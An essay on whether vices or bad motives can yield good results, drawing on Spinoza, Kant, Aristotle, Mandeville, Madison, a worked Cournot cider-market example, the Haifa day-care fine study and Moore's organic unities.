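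If Spinoza and Hume are right, everyone who controls himself does so by setting one passion against another, so the soldier can't be at fault for doing it. A mother who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby wants to sleep but wants more to comfort the child, and nobody calls her devotion a painted imitation of virtue. Plato may have agreed that self-control works this way. Scholars dispute how the *Phaedo* relates wisdom to virtue, but *Deficient virtue in the Phaedo* favours a reading on which true virtue requires desiring wisdom, not possessing it. A philosopher would then also control some desires with a stronger one, and the complaint about the soldier would be that he wants the wrong thing most.

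Spinoza made this complaint himself. He held that a man acts virtuously only to the extent that he acts because he understands, and that understanding good and evil produces a desire of its own. Later in the *Ethics* he wrote that someone who does good out of fear, to avoid something bad, isn't guided by reason. He compared a sick man, who eats food he dislikes because he is afraid of dying, with a healthy man who enjoys his dinner.

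Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), thought that virtue must do without such help. It can't be mere self-constraint, he wrote, because that might only be one inclination constraining another. He described a man who has set his heart on some pleasure and won't give it up however much it harms him. When the man learns that it would mean neglecting his sick father, he gives it up at once, though very reluctantly. Spinoza would presumably say that the man loved his father more than his pleasure, while Kant thought that the idea of duty alone had moved him. But Kant also held that every choice works through some feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and that moral feeling is special because it follows the thought of the moral law instead of coming before it. So he and Spinoza disagree about where the stronger feeling comes from, which would be hard to tell from the man's behavior.

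### Is virtue halfway between two vices?

In these cases one motive is stronger than another. Someone might hope for more from mixing bad motives in the right amounts, and Aristotle's doctrine of the mean can sound like a recipe for this. In *Moral Virtue*, the second book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he defined virtue as a trained habit of choosing the mean between two vices, one of excess and the other of deficiency. Courage lies between foolhardiness and cowardice, and liberality, the virtue of spending money well, lies between prodigality and stinginess.

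For Aristotle, the mean in fear, anger and pity is to feel them at the right times, towards the right people and in the right way. He distinguished this from the arithmetical middle. If ten pounds of food is too much for a man and two pounds is too little, it doesn't follow that his trainer should order six, which might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Aristotle also thought that some things, such as envy, malevolence, theft and murder, have no mean because they are bad in any amount. He pointed out that adultery is wrong whoever it is with and whenever it happens. A man who is both envious and malevolent therefore has nothing to gain by looking for a mean.

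Kant objected that virtue and vice differ in principle, not in degree. The miser's principle is to possess money without enjoying it, and the prodigal's is to spend it without a thought for keeping any. Thrift has a different principle from both, so a miser doesn't become thrifty just by spending more, or a prodigal by spending less. McAleer (2005), in *Kant and Aristotle on the Difficulty of Moral Knowledge*, points to another version of the objection. If only the degree mattered, a miser who gradually spent more would have to pass through virtue before becoming a prodigal, and virtue would be only a "vanishing" vice.

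Kant is surely right about the miser. Imagine a man who sits in the cold all week because he loves to look at his savings, and on Saturday loses a good part of them at the races trying to impress his friends. Over a year he may spend exactly as much as a sensible man with the same income. An accountant who saw only the totals couldn't tell them apart, but the man has two vices and no thrift. (Spinoza used nearly the same pair, luxury and avarice, as his example of conflicting emotions, and he classed both as kinds of love.)

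It is less clear whether any of this counts against Aristotle. Young (1996) argues in *The Doctrine of the Mean* that Aristotle was comparing patterns of feeling and conduct. A gentle person gets a little angry at a small provocation and extremely angry at an extreme one. An irascible person gets just as angry at an extreme provocation but overreacts to lesser ones. A meek person doesn't get very angry at anything. The gentle pattern lies between the other two, but mixing them doesn't produce it, as some invented numbers show.

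| Provocation | Gentle | Irascible | Meek | Half irascible, half meek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spilt drink | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| An insult | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| An attack on a child | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The mixed character responds correctly to the insult by luck. He is much too angry about the drink and not nearly angry enough about the child.

Some scholars read Aristotle's virtues as mixtures. Stephen Clark, whom Young discusses, suggests that fear and confidence merge to form courage. Aristotle did reason this way about other things. In his *Politics*, an oligarchy fines the rich if they miss jury service, and a democracy pays the poor to attend. He considered both constitutions bad because each serves its own rulers, but a city that adopts both policies gets both rich and poor onto juries and favours neither. Young finds no such reasoning in Aristotle's argument about virtue. He thinks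 the stingy man, the prodigal and the liberal man spend differently because they have different ideas of what wealth is. The stingy man sees it as something to possess, the prodigal as something to use, and the liberal man as something to use in living a worthwhile life. On this view they differ in principle, as Kant wanted, though the liberal man still spends more than the stingy man and less than the prodigal.

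Kant also asked who will tell us where the mean is, which this reply doesn't address. McAleer answers on Aristotle's behalf that no rule can, because finding the mean takes experience and a kind of perception. But Kant thought that the most ordinary person must be able to see what duty requires, and it does seem unfair to blame people for missing a mean they couldn't see.

Aristotle did find a use for the opposite vice in training. He advised people to notice which way they naturally lean and to drag themselves the other way, as one straightens a warped piece of wood. A timid man might deliberately err on the side of rashness for a while, without trying to acquire rashness as a second vice. He will need help judging how far to go because, as Aristotle observes in *Moral Virtue*, brave men look foolhardy to a coward.

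The English essayist G. K. Chesterton disliked any talk of balance that made virtue sound lukewarm. In the sixth chapter of *Orthodoxy* (1908), he argued that Christianity keeps opposed passions side by side at full strength, like red and white on a shield, rather than blending them into pink. In his example, a soldier surrounded by enemies needs a fierce wish to live, or he will give up, and a strange carelessness about dying, or he will be too frightened to fight his way out. In the same way, a Christian should be furious about a theft and kind to the thief.

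Aristotle's gentle person is closer to Chesterton's view than Chesterton supposed, since he too is extremely angry when the cause is extreme. Hume's account of contrary passions is harder to reconcile with that view. If such passions cancel out, the surrounded soldier should end up calm and indifferent. Hume did allow that passions with quite different objects don't affect each other, like liquids in separate bottles, so anger at a theft might coexist with kindness to the thief. But the soldier's two passions both concern his own life, so on Hume's account they would still cancel out.

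Even if Chesterton was right, his view doesn't support making a virtue out of vices, because neither the wish to live nor a readiness to die for a good reason is a vice. A man with both cowardice and recklessness at full strength would be a danger to the people around him.

### Doing right by coincidence

Philosophers writing about moral worth have recently returned to Plato's complaint. Tal and Tierney (2022), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic. This is the right thing to do, but she does it to get good student evaluations. Most people would deny her any moral credit, because she does the right thing by accident. In other circumstances, the same motive would have led her to inflate grades or cancel classes.

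Philosophers disagree about what she is missing. Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King think she must give the extensions because it is right. Sliwa also requires her to know that it is right, while Johnson King requires only that she deliberately try to do right and succeed. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits think she must act for the reasons that make the extensions right, such as the students' well-being. On their view, she could deserve credit even if she wrongly believed she was neglecting her duty. Tal and Tierney think both kinds of motive can add to an act's worth, since both seem to affect how much blame a wrong act deserves. The soldier who stays only because he fears his friends' contempt has neither kind of motive.

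The accident is easiest to see when two vices happen to balance. Suppose the soldier has orders to hold a bridge, and that he is vain as well as afraid. Give each vice a strength from 0 to 10 and assume, with Hume, that only the difference affects what he does. If his fear is at least as strong as his vanity, he runs. If his vanity exceeds his fear by more than 3, he charges out alone to win a medal and leaves the bridge open. He holds the bridge only if

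0 < vanity − fear ≤ 3.

With vanity at 6 and fear at 5, he holds the bridge. He would have run if his vanity had been only 4, or charged if his fear had been only 2. The villagers behind the bridge are safe because his two faults happened to be nearly equal in strength.

This argument from coincidence works less well against a man whose vanity always outweighs his fear. A second soldier might be so proud of his reputation for steadiness that he never gives in to fear. He also never charges out alone, because a steady man wouldn't, and in twenty years he has held every bridge. He would have run if he had been less vain, but a man who stays out of loyalty would also have run if he had been less loyal. Any motive fails if it is weak enough, so this can't be what makes a right act accidental.

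It also isn't enough to ask whether the motive would lead a person wrong in other circumstances. In Barbara Herman's example, a kind person helps a stranger who is struggling with a heavy painting, but the stranger is stealing it. Philosophers on Sliwa's side take this as evidence that kindness alone doesn't give an act moral worth. Markovits replies that when someone acts for the reasons that make an act right, it is no coincidence that the act is right, so it doesn't matter what the same person might have done for an art thief.

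Her reply also helps to explain what is wrong with the vain soldier. He holds the bridge because people will admire him for it, but it is right to hold it because the villagers will die if he leaves. Acting for admiration coincides with doing what is right as long as his comrades can see him and admire the right things. If he has to keep watch alone at night, he has no reason to stay awake. If he joins a regiment that despises mercy, he will help to shoot its prisoners as steadily as he held the bridge.

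Hume was more generous to vanity. In his essay "Of the Dignity or Meanness of Human Nature" (1741), he wrote that loving the fame of good deeds comes very close to loving good deeds for their own sake. Adam Smith distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. A soldier who would be ashamed of an undeserved medal has a reason to stay awake on night watch, even if nobody would ever know he had slept. But he can't want to deserve praise for his courage without caring whether he is really brave, so it is misleading to call his motive vanity.

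Suppose instead that the soldier wants only the praise, and that he always has an audience of perfect judges. He will then always do the right thing, so the argument from coincidence hardly applies. It would still seem odd to give him the same credit as a man who stays because he cares about the villagers. If so, moral worth depends on what a person cares about as well as on how reliably he does the right thing, and this has to be a separate premise. Anyone who cares only about reliability will see nothing wrong with the vain soldier.

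It also matters whether a person sets his vices against each other on purpose. Suppose an officer knows he is a coward who can't bear to look ridiculous. He cares about his men, so he asks to stand at the front, where they can all see him. Once the shooting starts, only the fear of looking ridiculous keeps him there. He still seems to deserve credit, because he arranged this for their sake. Even Kant advised people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, since the pity they feel there can help them do what the thought of duty alone might not. But the officer's plan deserves credit because he already had a good motive when he made it.

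A person who lacks a good motive may still acquire one by habit. Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things, and he ranked the courage of citizens who face danger from shame and a wish for honour highest among the imperfect kinds. Kant likewise wrote that someone who often helps others, and sees that it does them good, will come to love them. He warned, though, that a mere habit of acting well gives little protection against new temptations. So a soldier who at first stays at his post because he fears his friends' contempt may, after some years, stay for their sake. Neither philosopher offered evidence of how often this happens, and a soldier may also serve for twenty years and still act only for his friends' approval.

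## Can institutions turn bad motives into public benefits?

A commander can rarely tell which of his soldiers care about the villagers and which only want admiration. If he can arrange things so that vain and frightened soldiers hold the bridge too, he may not need to know. Governments have the same problem with officials and traders. In a 1741 essay, Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his own interest. He admitted that this is false of most people, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact.

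### The hive and its managers

Bernard Mandeville's 1705 poem *The Grumbling Hive* described a rich and powerful hive in which nearly every bee was a cheat. Lawyers stirred up quarrels for the fees, doctors cared more about their reputations than their patients, and ministers robbed the king they served. Yet the bees' luxury employed a million of the poor, and their pride employed a million more. The bees kept changing their minds about food, furniture and clothes, which was good for trade. Even the very poor lived better than the rich had before.

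The bees still complained, mostly about each other. One who had made a fortune by cheating his master, the king and the poor was furious with a glover for selling him lambskin as kid. Jove lost patience and made them all honest. Debtors now paid willingly, so most of the lawyers left, as did the gaolers and the smiths who made locks and iron doors. Nobody wanted new palaces or the latest fashions, which ruined the builders and weavers. The few bees who remained fought off their enemies and flew into a hollow tree.

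Mandeville presented this outcome as partly good, since the bees in the tree are brave, healthy and content. He claimed that a nation can't have wealth and military fame without vice, and that anyone who wants the honesty of a golden age must also be ready to eat acorns. A reader can accept both claims and still prefer life in the tree.

Mandeville also didn't think that vice does any good by itself. He compared it to a vine, which chokes other plants until someone ties and cuts it, and wrote that vice is beneficial "when it's by Justice lopt and bound". In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), the book he built around the poem, he credited the benefits to "the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician". The Grub Street Project's *Bernard Mandeville (1670–1733)* treats this need for management as a main difference between him and Adam Smith, who saw much less need for it.

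According to George H. Smith's *Self-Interest and Social Order in Classical Liberalism* (2015), Mandeville thought that early rulers used flattery to get people to put the public first, because they had no real reward to offer. They told their subjects that human beings were noble creatures who ought to be ashamed of living for their appetites, and people restrained themselves out of pride. George Smith finds this fanciful and points out that Mandeville never explained how the rulers became so much wiser than everyone else. Mandeville also left it unclear why they would use their skill for the public. In his poem, Justice takes bribes and punishes only the desperate and the poor.

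The poem has a case like that of the hospital's two treasurers. Before Jove intervenes, three bees share each public office so that they can watch one another, but they often help one another steal. Afterwards, one honest bee does the work of all three.

Scholars still disagree about how much management Mandeville wanted. Luban (2015), in *Bernard Mandeville as moralist and materialist*, notes that some read him as an early defender of free markets and others as a supporter of government intervention. Furuya (2002), in *The 'private vices, public benefits' controversy*, stresses that he wanted statesmen to keep the balance of foreign trade favourable. On either reading, someone has to restrain private vices for the public to benefit from them.

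### Is self-interest a vice?

Francis Hutcheson, a philosopher who taught at Glasgow, complained that "private vices, public benefits" could mean five things. Vices might be benefits in themselves, they might be the natural and necessary means to public happiness, or skilful governors might make them lead to it. Vices might also be a necessary result of prosperity, or just a likely one, given how corrupt people are. In the last two cases, vice would accompany wealth without producing it.

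Hutcheson also objected to Mandeville's definitions, which counted anything beyond the bare necessities as luxury. Hutcheson replied that in ordinary usage luxury meant spending more than one can reasonably afford and so neglecting one's family or other duties, and intemperance meant eating or drinking enough to damage one's health or work. By these definitions, whether drinking a bottle of wine is a vice depends on the drinker's means, health and duties.

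Hutcheson replied that the money spent on vice would still create jobs if people spent it on something else. A drunkard keeps an innkeeper in business, but if he had spent the same money on food and clothes for his family, he would have kept a baker and a tailor in business. This is a good answer about one drunkard, but it works less well for Mandeville's hive, where the reformed bees want less and so spend less overall. For this reason, the economist John Maynard Keynes later took the poem seriously as a story about a community that suddenly decides to save. But even then the jobs depend on the spending, which could just as well pay people to build a hospital.

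Adam Smith, in *The theory of moral sentiments* (1759), said that Mandeville's "great fallacy" was to treat every passion as wholly vicious if it is vicious in any degree or in any direction. Once a taste for music or a well-made coat counts as vice, it is easy to find vices that benefit the public. As Luban explains, if all self-love is a vice and everything people do comes from self-love, Mandeville's slogan is true by definition, but it doesn't help answer the practical question of which vices lead to which benefits. Many of Mandeville's critics agreed that commerce was beneficial but objected to his calling it vicious.

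Hume suggested a more careful version in an essay of 1752. He allowed that two opposite vices in a state may be better than either alone, but he refused to call vice advantageous in itself. A rich man who is extravagant, lazy and indifferent to other people at least employs a cook and a gardener. If someone cures only his extravagance, he will do nothing for anybody. It would be best to cure all three faults. In Mandeville's hive a courtier treats his mistress to peas at Christmas, and Hume remarked that the labour of raising such a dish would give a whole family bread for six months.

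### Setting passions to work

The economist Albert Hirschman traced the history of such ideas in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). He argued that early modern writers who had given up on preaching saw three ways to deal with dangerous passions. A ruler could suppress them by force, society could put them to use, or people could use a harmless passion, which Hirschman called a countervailing passion, to restrain a harmful one.

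The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico had the second way in mind. In a passage that Hirschman quotes, Vico named ferocity, avarice and ambition as the three vices that lead mankind astray, and said that society turns them into national defence, commerce and politics. He took this as proof of divine providence. Hirschman complained that Vico never explained the conditions under which this happens. It doesn't happen everywhere, since ferocious men can loot a country as well as defend it.

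Opposing one passion to another at least offers an explanation of how bad motives could benefit the public. The blog post *Hirschman on the passions* recounts that Hume wanted the love of gain to restrain the love of pleasure, and that by the eighteenth century many writers thought greed was the passion best suited to controlling the others. They valued it because it was constant and predictable. A man seeking glory, by contrast, may start a war on a whim. Montesquieu thought the spirit of commerce brought frugality, moderation and order. The Scottish economist James Steuart expected it to restrain rulers too, because merchants' wealth is hard for a statesman to seize.

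Hirschman didn't think these hopes came true. He discussed a warning from Alexis de Tocqueville that a nation which asks nothing of its government but order is already a slave at heart. If everyone is busy with work, nobody is watching what the ruler does.

James Madison proposed making rulers check one another. In Federalist 51 (1788), one of a series of essays defending the new American Constitution, he wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch of government should have the power to resist the others, and its members should have personal reasons to use it. A senator who cares only about his own importance, for example, will resist a president who tries to weaken the Senate. Madison described this policy as "supplying, by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives". Because the legislature is the strongest branch, the Constitution divides it into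 two houses chosen in different ways. It also lets the president veto bills.

He applied the same reasoning to voters. He thought that in a large country with many religions, trades and regions, a majority would rarely unite for an unjust purpose, because it would have to consist of groups that want different things.

This is a mutual check, since the senator and the president make no agreement. But it relies on a senator's importance being tied to the Senate's. In 2006 the American legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties had changed this. If a senator's career depends mostly on his party and his party holds the presidency, he may do better by going along with the president. They concluded that the branches check each other mainly when different parties control them.

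### Two cider makers

Markets provide the clearest example, because there one can calculate what the conflict is worth. Suppose a town buys Q barrels of cider a month when the price is

P = 100 − Q

and that each barrel costs 10 to make. Total welfare is the makers' profits plus the customers' surplus, which is the difference between what the barrels are worth to the customers and what they pay.

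A single maker earns (90 − Q)Q. This is greatest when Q is 45, so he charges 55 and earns 2,025. The customers' surplus is 45²/2, or 1,012.5, so total welfare is 3,037.5.

Now suppose there are two makers, and each decides how much to make while taking the other's output as given. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of rivalry in 1838. If one maker produces *q* barrels, the other does best by producing (90 − *q*)/2. Both do their best only when each produces 30, so the town gets 60 barrels at a price of 40.

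| | Barrels | Price | Profit of each maker | Customers' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One maker | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Two rivals | 60 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Two makers who collude | 45 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Price equal to cost | 90 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |

The two rivals are as greedy as the single maker. Neither wants cheap cider for the town, but each keeps producing because he gets all the profit on an extra barrel, while the fall in price hurts them both. Their rivalry raises the town's total welfare by 562.5 a month. The total is still 450 below the best possible result, which needs a price that no greedy maker would choose. More rivals would raise it further, to about 4,017 with ten.

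If the two makers agree to produce 22.5 barrels each, they are compromising, since each would like the whole market, with its profit of 2,025, but settles for half of it. Each earns 1,012.5 instead of 900, and the customers lose 787.5. Total welfare falls back to 3,037.5, the same as under the single maker, so the public is better off when the two makers compete than when they compromise.

### What has to be in place

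Greed also gives the makers a reason to break their agreement. If one keeps to his 22.5 barrels, the other can produce 33.75 and earn about 1,139, leaving his partner with 759. This temptation may not be enough to protect customers, because the makers will be in business next month too. If cheating would bring back the old rivalry for good, a cheat gains about 127 once and then loses 112.5 every month. Unless he cares very little about the future, he will keep his word. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people of the same trade seldom meet, even for fun, without the talk ending in "a conspiracy against the public".

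So the town needs a way to discourage collusion. Courts can refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements and can punish the parties to them. Many competition authorities also promise not to punish the first cartel member who confesses, so each maker has reason to worry that the other will confess first. This restores some of the suspicion that kept the two treasurers honest for ten years.

The rivals must also be roughly equal. If the second maker's costs rose from 10 to 55 a barrel, he couldn't sell anything at a profit even at the monopoly price, and the first would be the only seller in town. Likewise, a senate with no control over money or laws wouldn't restrain a president, however ambitious its members were.

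Competition benefits customers only as long as someone enforces its rules. A cider maker who burns down his rival's press raises his own profit from 900 to 2,025 a month, far more than he could gain by making better cider. The police have to make such crimes a harder way to profit than selling cider.

The calculations so far count only people who make or drink cider. Suppose the waste from each barrel fouls a stream and does 50 worth of harm to people downstream. Total welfare is then 3,600 − 3,000 = 600 with two rivals and 3,037.5 − 2,250 = 787.5 with a cartel. The compromise is now better for everyone taken together because less cider is made. In this example, that holds whenever the harm exceeds 37.5 a barrel. We can expect a contest between selfish people to serve only those whose custom or votes they are competing for. Madison's rival factions, for example, did nothing for the enslaved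 people of Virginia, who had no votes.

### Who upholds the rules?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claimed that even a race of devils could set up a state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants general laws for his own safety but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. Their constitution must make these private inclinations check one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no such inclinations. Kant thought such a constitution could make someone a good citizen without making him morally good.

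Kant's devils are selfish but prudent. They want to survive, so punishment can deter them. A devil who enjoyed burning his neighbour's barn enough to sacrifice his own would be harder to govern. Bad motives can therefore support a state only if the people who have them are fairly prudent.

It is also hard to see who would carry out the punishment. The cider maker with the matches stands to gain 1,125 a month, and he could offer a devil in the police most of it to leave him unpunished. The state might promise an inspector a bigger sum for reporting the policeman, but another devil would have to pay the reward, and he would rather keep it. Kant described this regress in his 1784 essay "Idea for a Universal History", where he wrote that man is an animal who needs a master, but the master is also an animal who needs one. He thought that no perfect solution was possible and that even an approximate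 one would require, among other things, a good will, though in 1795 he seemed to think that the devils could do without one.

One defence of the later claim is that the devils could watch each other in a circle. Each would punish a neighbour who failed to do his duty, because he would expect to suffer for not punishing him. If they all expected this to continue, none of them would gain by stopping. But the two cider makers keep up their conspiracy in the same way, because each expects rivalry if he cheats, and the three bees who shared an office were also watching each other. Selfish people who think ahead can sustain either a good constitution or a corrupt one, and their selfishness doesn't determine which.

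Madison relied on better motives as well as on institutions. In Federalist 51 he called the mutual checks "auxiliary precautions" and said that the primary control on a government was its dependence on the people. A purely selfish voter is a weak control, though. If a corrupt official costs him £100 a year and his vote has one chance in a million of removing the man, voting is worth a hundredth of a penny to him, and he won't spend an evening reading about the candidates. Madison wrote in Federalist 55 that people have qualities that justify some esteem and confidence, and that republican government depends on these qualities more than any other form does. The same year, he told the Virginia convention that expecting any form of government to secure liberty without virtue in the people was "a chimerical idea".

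Checks can still reduce how much virtue a country needs. If every official guards his own powers against the others, voters have to notice only the abuses that officials have agreed to share. The system must include a few honest people, but a juror who won't take a bribe, or a clerk who reports a cartel at some risk to himself, may be enough to keep many selfish people to the rules.

### The price of being late

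This would be a serious weakness if rules designed for selfish people also made people more selfish. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four served as a control group. The six centres cancelled the fine at the start of the seventeenth week without giving a reason.

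The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week, calculated from the results Gneezy and Rustichini published for each centre.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

When day-care centres in Israel fined parents for picking up their children late, lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. The fine was small compared with a parking fine, which was 75 shekels at the time, or a babysitter's wage of 15 to 20 shekels an hour. None of the money went to the teachers who stayed late.

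People usually explain the result by saying that the fine replaced a moral duty with a price. On this view, parents had thought of the teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse, but the fine led them to see her as someone selling a service, and they bought as much as they liked. Gneezy and Rustichini offered this explanation but noticed that it doesn't easily account for the last four weeks, when the service was free again and the parents might have gone back to feeling guilty. They had to add a further rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

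They also offered an explanation in which the parents are selfish throughout. The contract didn't mention lateness, so at first parents didn't know what the manager would do if they were late too often. She might even expel their child. When she announced a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded that she was too mild to do anything worse, and they still believed it after she cancelled the fine. If this is right, the fine removed a fear that had kept parents punctual, and didn't weaken anybody's better motives.

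Gneezy and Rustichini said their data couldn't refute either explanation, but they found some support for the moral one in another experiment. They paid people 60 shekels to come and answer fifty questions from an IQ test. Those who were promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who were promised nothing extra. The manager's mildness can't explain this result, though a dislike of being offered a trivial sum might.

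### Fines that worked

Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began to fine late parents at its thirty-two after-school centres in January 2013. The average number of late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Only about 0.6 per cent of pickups had been late to begin with, but the lateness annoyed the staff. The mayor told the council that one parent who arrived an hour late had been seen shopping at Monoprix beforehand.

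Deschamps and Pénin credit three features of the scheme. The town consulted the parents before introducing the fine, and it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff, not by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

It is hard to say which of these mattered, because the town introduced them all together at all its centres. We would also expect the drop under either explanation of the Haifa result. If parents in Haifa had stopped feeling guilty, the French campaign may have reminded parents why they should feel guilty. If parents in Haifa had instead learned that they risked nothing worse than a fine, the French parents still risked more, because the town could exclude their children.

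A survey also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. People who read online about a similar day-care centre said they would be less inclined to be late if there were a fine, and they went back to their earlier answers once it ended. A second scenario, about reporting income for tax, gave the same pattern, with little sign that fines drove out social motives. But people answering a questionnaire may not know what they would do with a real child waiting and a bus running late. The Haifa study also covered only ten centres in one city, so the size of the effect and how often it occurs are still uncertain.

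### Laws for knaves

In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles argued more broadly that incentives often alter people's moral motives. Economists had usually assumed, he said, that the two simply add up, so that a fine for bad conduct leaves people's sense of duty unchanged. But people also infer from an incentive what its designer thinks of them, and that everybody in the situation is looking after himself. Over the years, incentives may also shape people's character, so a constitution designed for knaves could help make people knavish.

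Bowles's opening example is the Boston fire department. In December 2001 the fire commissioner ended unlimited paid sick leave and said he would dock the pay of anyone who took more than fifteen sick days a year. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Anger at the commissioner would explain these figures about as well as a lost sense of duty. But Bowles could reply that the insult was part of the incentive, since the firefighters now knew the commissioner took them for shirkers.

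Other evidence is less open to this doubt. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About half said yes. When the researchers asked again and offered yearly compensation, only about a quarter did. In games that Juan-Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues ran in Colombian villages, people took less from an imaginary shared forest than a selfish person would have. After the researchers introduced a small, occasionally enforced fine, the villagers came to behave more selfishly.

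Incentives don't always have this effect. Field trials of gift cards, days off and other rewards for giving blood have mostly found that donations go up, although the British social researcher Richard Titmuss had warned in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would discourage donors. Deschamps and Pénin also mention evidence that a bonus can strengthen people's other motives if they see it as recognition.

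Bowles accepted this. He didn't want to abolish fines and rewards, and he thought they could support better motives when people understood the moral reason for them. His example was Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, which followed a publicity campaign in 2002. Shoppers gave up nearly all their plastic bags within weeks, although most could easily have afforded the few cents.

He also pointed out that people in market societies are not especially selfish. When researchers ran bargaining games in small-scale societies around the world, the groups that traded more with outsiders tended to make more generous offers to strangers. Bowles thought the rule of law partly explained why such motives survive in market societies. Someone who expects the courts to deal with a swindler risks less by trusting a stranger. Similarly, Deschamps and Pénin suggest that punctual parents make the effort partly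 because they believe other parents do, and may stop if they see latecomers go unpunished. A fine can therefore help keep these parents punctual, provided they don't see it as a price for being late.

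## Can two bad things make a good whole?

Cheap cider and a safe repair fund are effects of rivalry between selfish people, and an effect can be good even if its cause is not. Some philosophers have made the stranger suggestion that two bad things can be better together than apart even if their combination has no good effects.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore developed the idea of an organic whole, whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, points out that the idea is especially convincing in art, where an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Moore's first example was seeing something beautiful. He thought that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, although consciousness alone and a beautiful object nobody sees each have little.

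### Adding up a punishment

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore distinguished two things that people might mean by the value of a whole. One is the value that comes only from combining the parts, which he called its value "as a whole". The other, its value "on the whole", also includes the parts:

value on the whole = value from the combination + values of the parts.

His test case was deserved punishment, which consists of two evils, wickedness and pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wickedness is worth −10, the pain is worth −4, and combining them adds 11. The total is −10 − 4 + 11 = −3, which is still bad, but less bad than either evil alone. The result depends heavily on how much the combination adds.

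| The combination adds | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | Worse than the wickedness alone |
| 7 | −7 | Better than the wickedness alone, worse than the pain alone |
| 11 | −3 | Better than either alone |
| 15 | +1 | Good |

For the whole to be good, the combination would have to add more than 14. Moore saw no reason to think that a whole made up only of two great evils is ever good, but he thought the smaller improvement could matter in practice. If a man has already done something wicked, it may be worth making him suffer for it, even if this neither deters anyone nor reforms him, because the total rises from −10 to −3. This improvement gives nobody a reason to commit crimes so that the courts can punish them, since a world with neither the crime nor the punishment would stand at 0.

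Moore said only what would follow *if* two evils together were less bad than either alone, and this condition is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose an innocent man is in prison for attempted murder, and his pain is worth −4. If he had attempted the murder, his wickedness would be worth −10 and the combination would add 11, for a total of −3. On these numbers, it would be better if he had attempted it. A believer in retribution can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the combination adds only 7. Punishment then still improves on unpunished wickedness, but undeserved pain is no longer worse than wickedness and pain together. Someone who thinks that only deterrence can justify punishment will say that the combination adds nothing, and Moore's formula doesn't show that this is wrong.

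### Pity at the theatre

Moore believed in what he called mixed goods, which are good on the whole although they contain something bad or ugly as an essential part. Compassion is one, because a compassionate person has to think of someone's suffering and hate it. Pitying a man who is happy with good reason would not be admirable. Courage also requires the thought of something bad to face.

However, the thought of an evil need not be an evil. When a theatre audience pities King Lear, nobody is suffering. If Lear were real, Moore held, his suffering would take away more value than the pity could add. Moore still thought that pity for real suffering is somewhat better, as a whole, than pity for imaginary suffering. Suppose that pity for an imaginary Lear is worth 3, pity for a real one is worth 4, and real suffering is worth −10. A real Lear with a sympathetic friend then comes to −6, which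 is better than −10 for a real Lear whom nobody pities but much worse than 3 for an imaginary Lear whom the audience pities.

Moore concluded that an ideal world would include the thought of evils but no actual ones. He therefore rejected the argument that God allows suffering so that people can be compassionate. He accepted that an evil could in principle be a necessary part of the greatest good, but saw no reason to believe that any evil in this world is.

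### Balancing an evil and defeating it

In a 1968 paper, "The Defeat of Good and Evil", the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished balancing an evil off from defeating it. Suppose a man has a toothache worth −10 and gets pleasure worth 7 from reading a novel. The total is −3, the same as for the punishment. But the pleasure balances off some of the toothache's badness, and the punishment has no good part that could do this. If the wickedness and pain together are still only −3, their combination has defeated some of their badness.

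*Chisholm's definition of organic unity* (Lemos, 2010) discusses Chisholm's definition of defeat, which doesn't require adding up the values of the parts. Roughly, a whole defeats some of a part's badness if the part is worse than the whole and no separate good part can explain the difference. The toothache is worse than the toothache with the novel, but the novel explains the difference, so this is not defeat. In the punishment, only the combination explains the difference.

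The difference shows when the bad part is removed. Without the toothache, the reader would be at 7, so he has good reason to wish it gone. Without the pain, the punished man's wickedness would be back at −10, so someone who thinks the pain defeats some of the wickedness has a reason to want the pain for its own sake.

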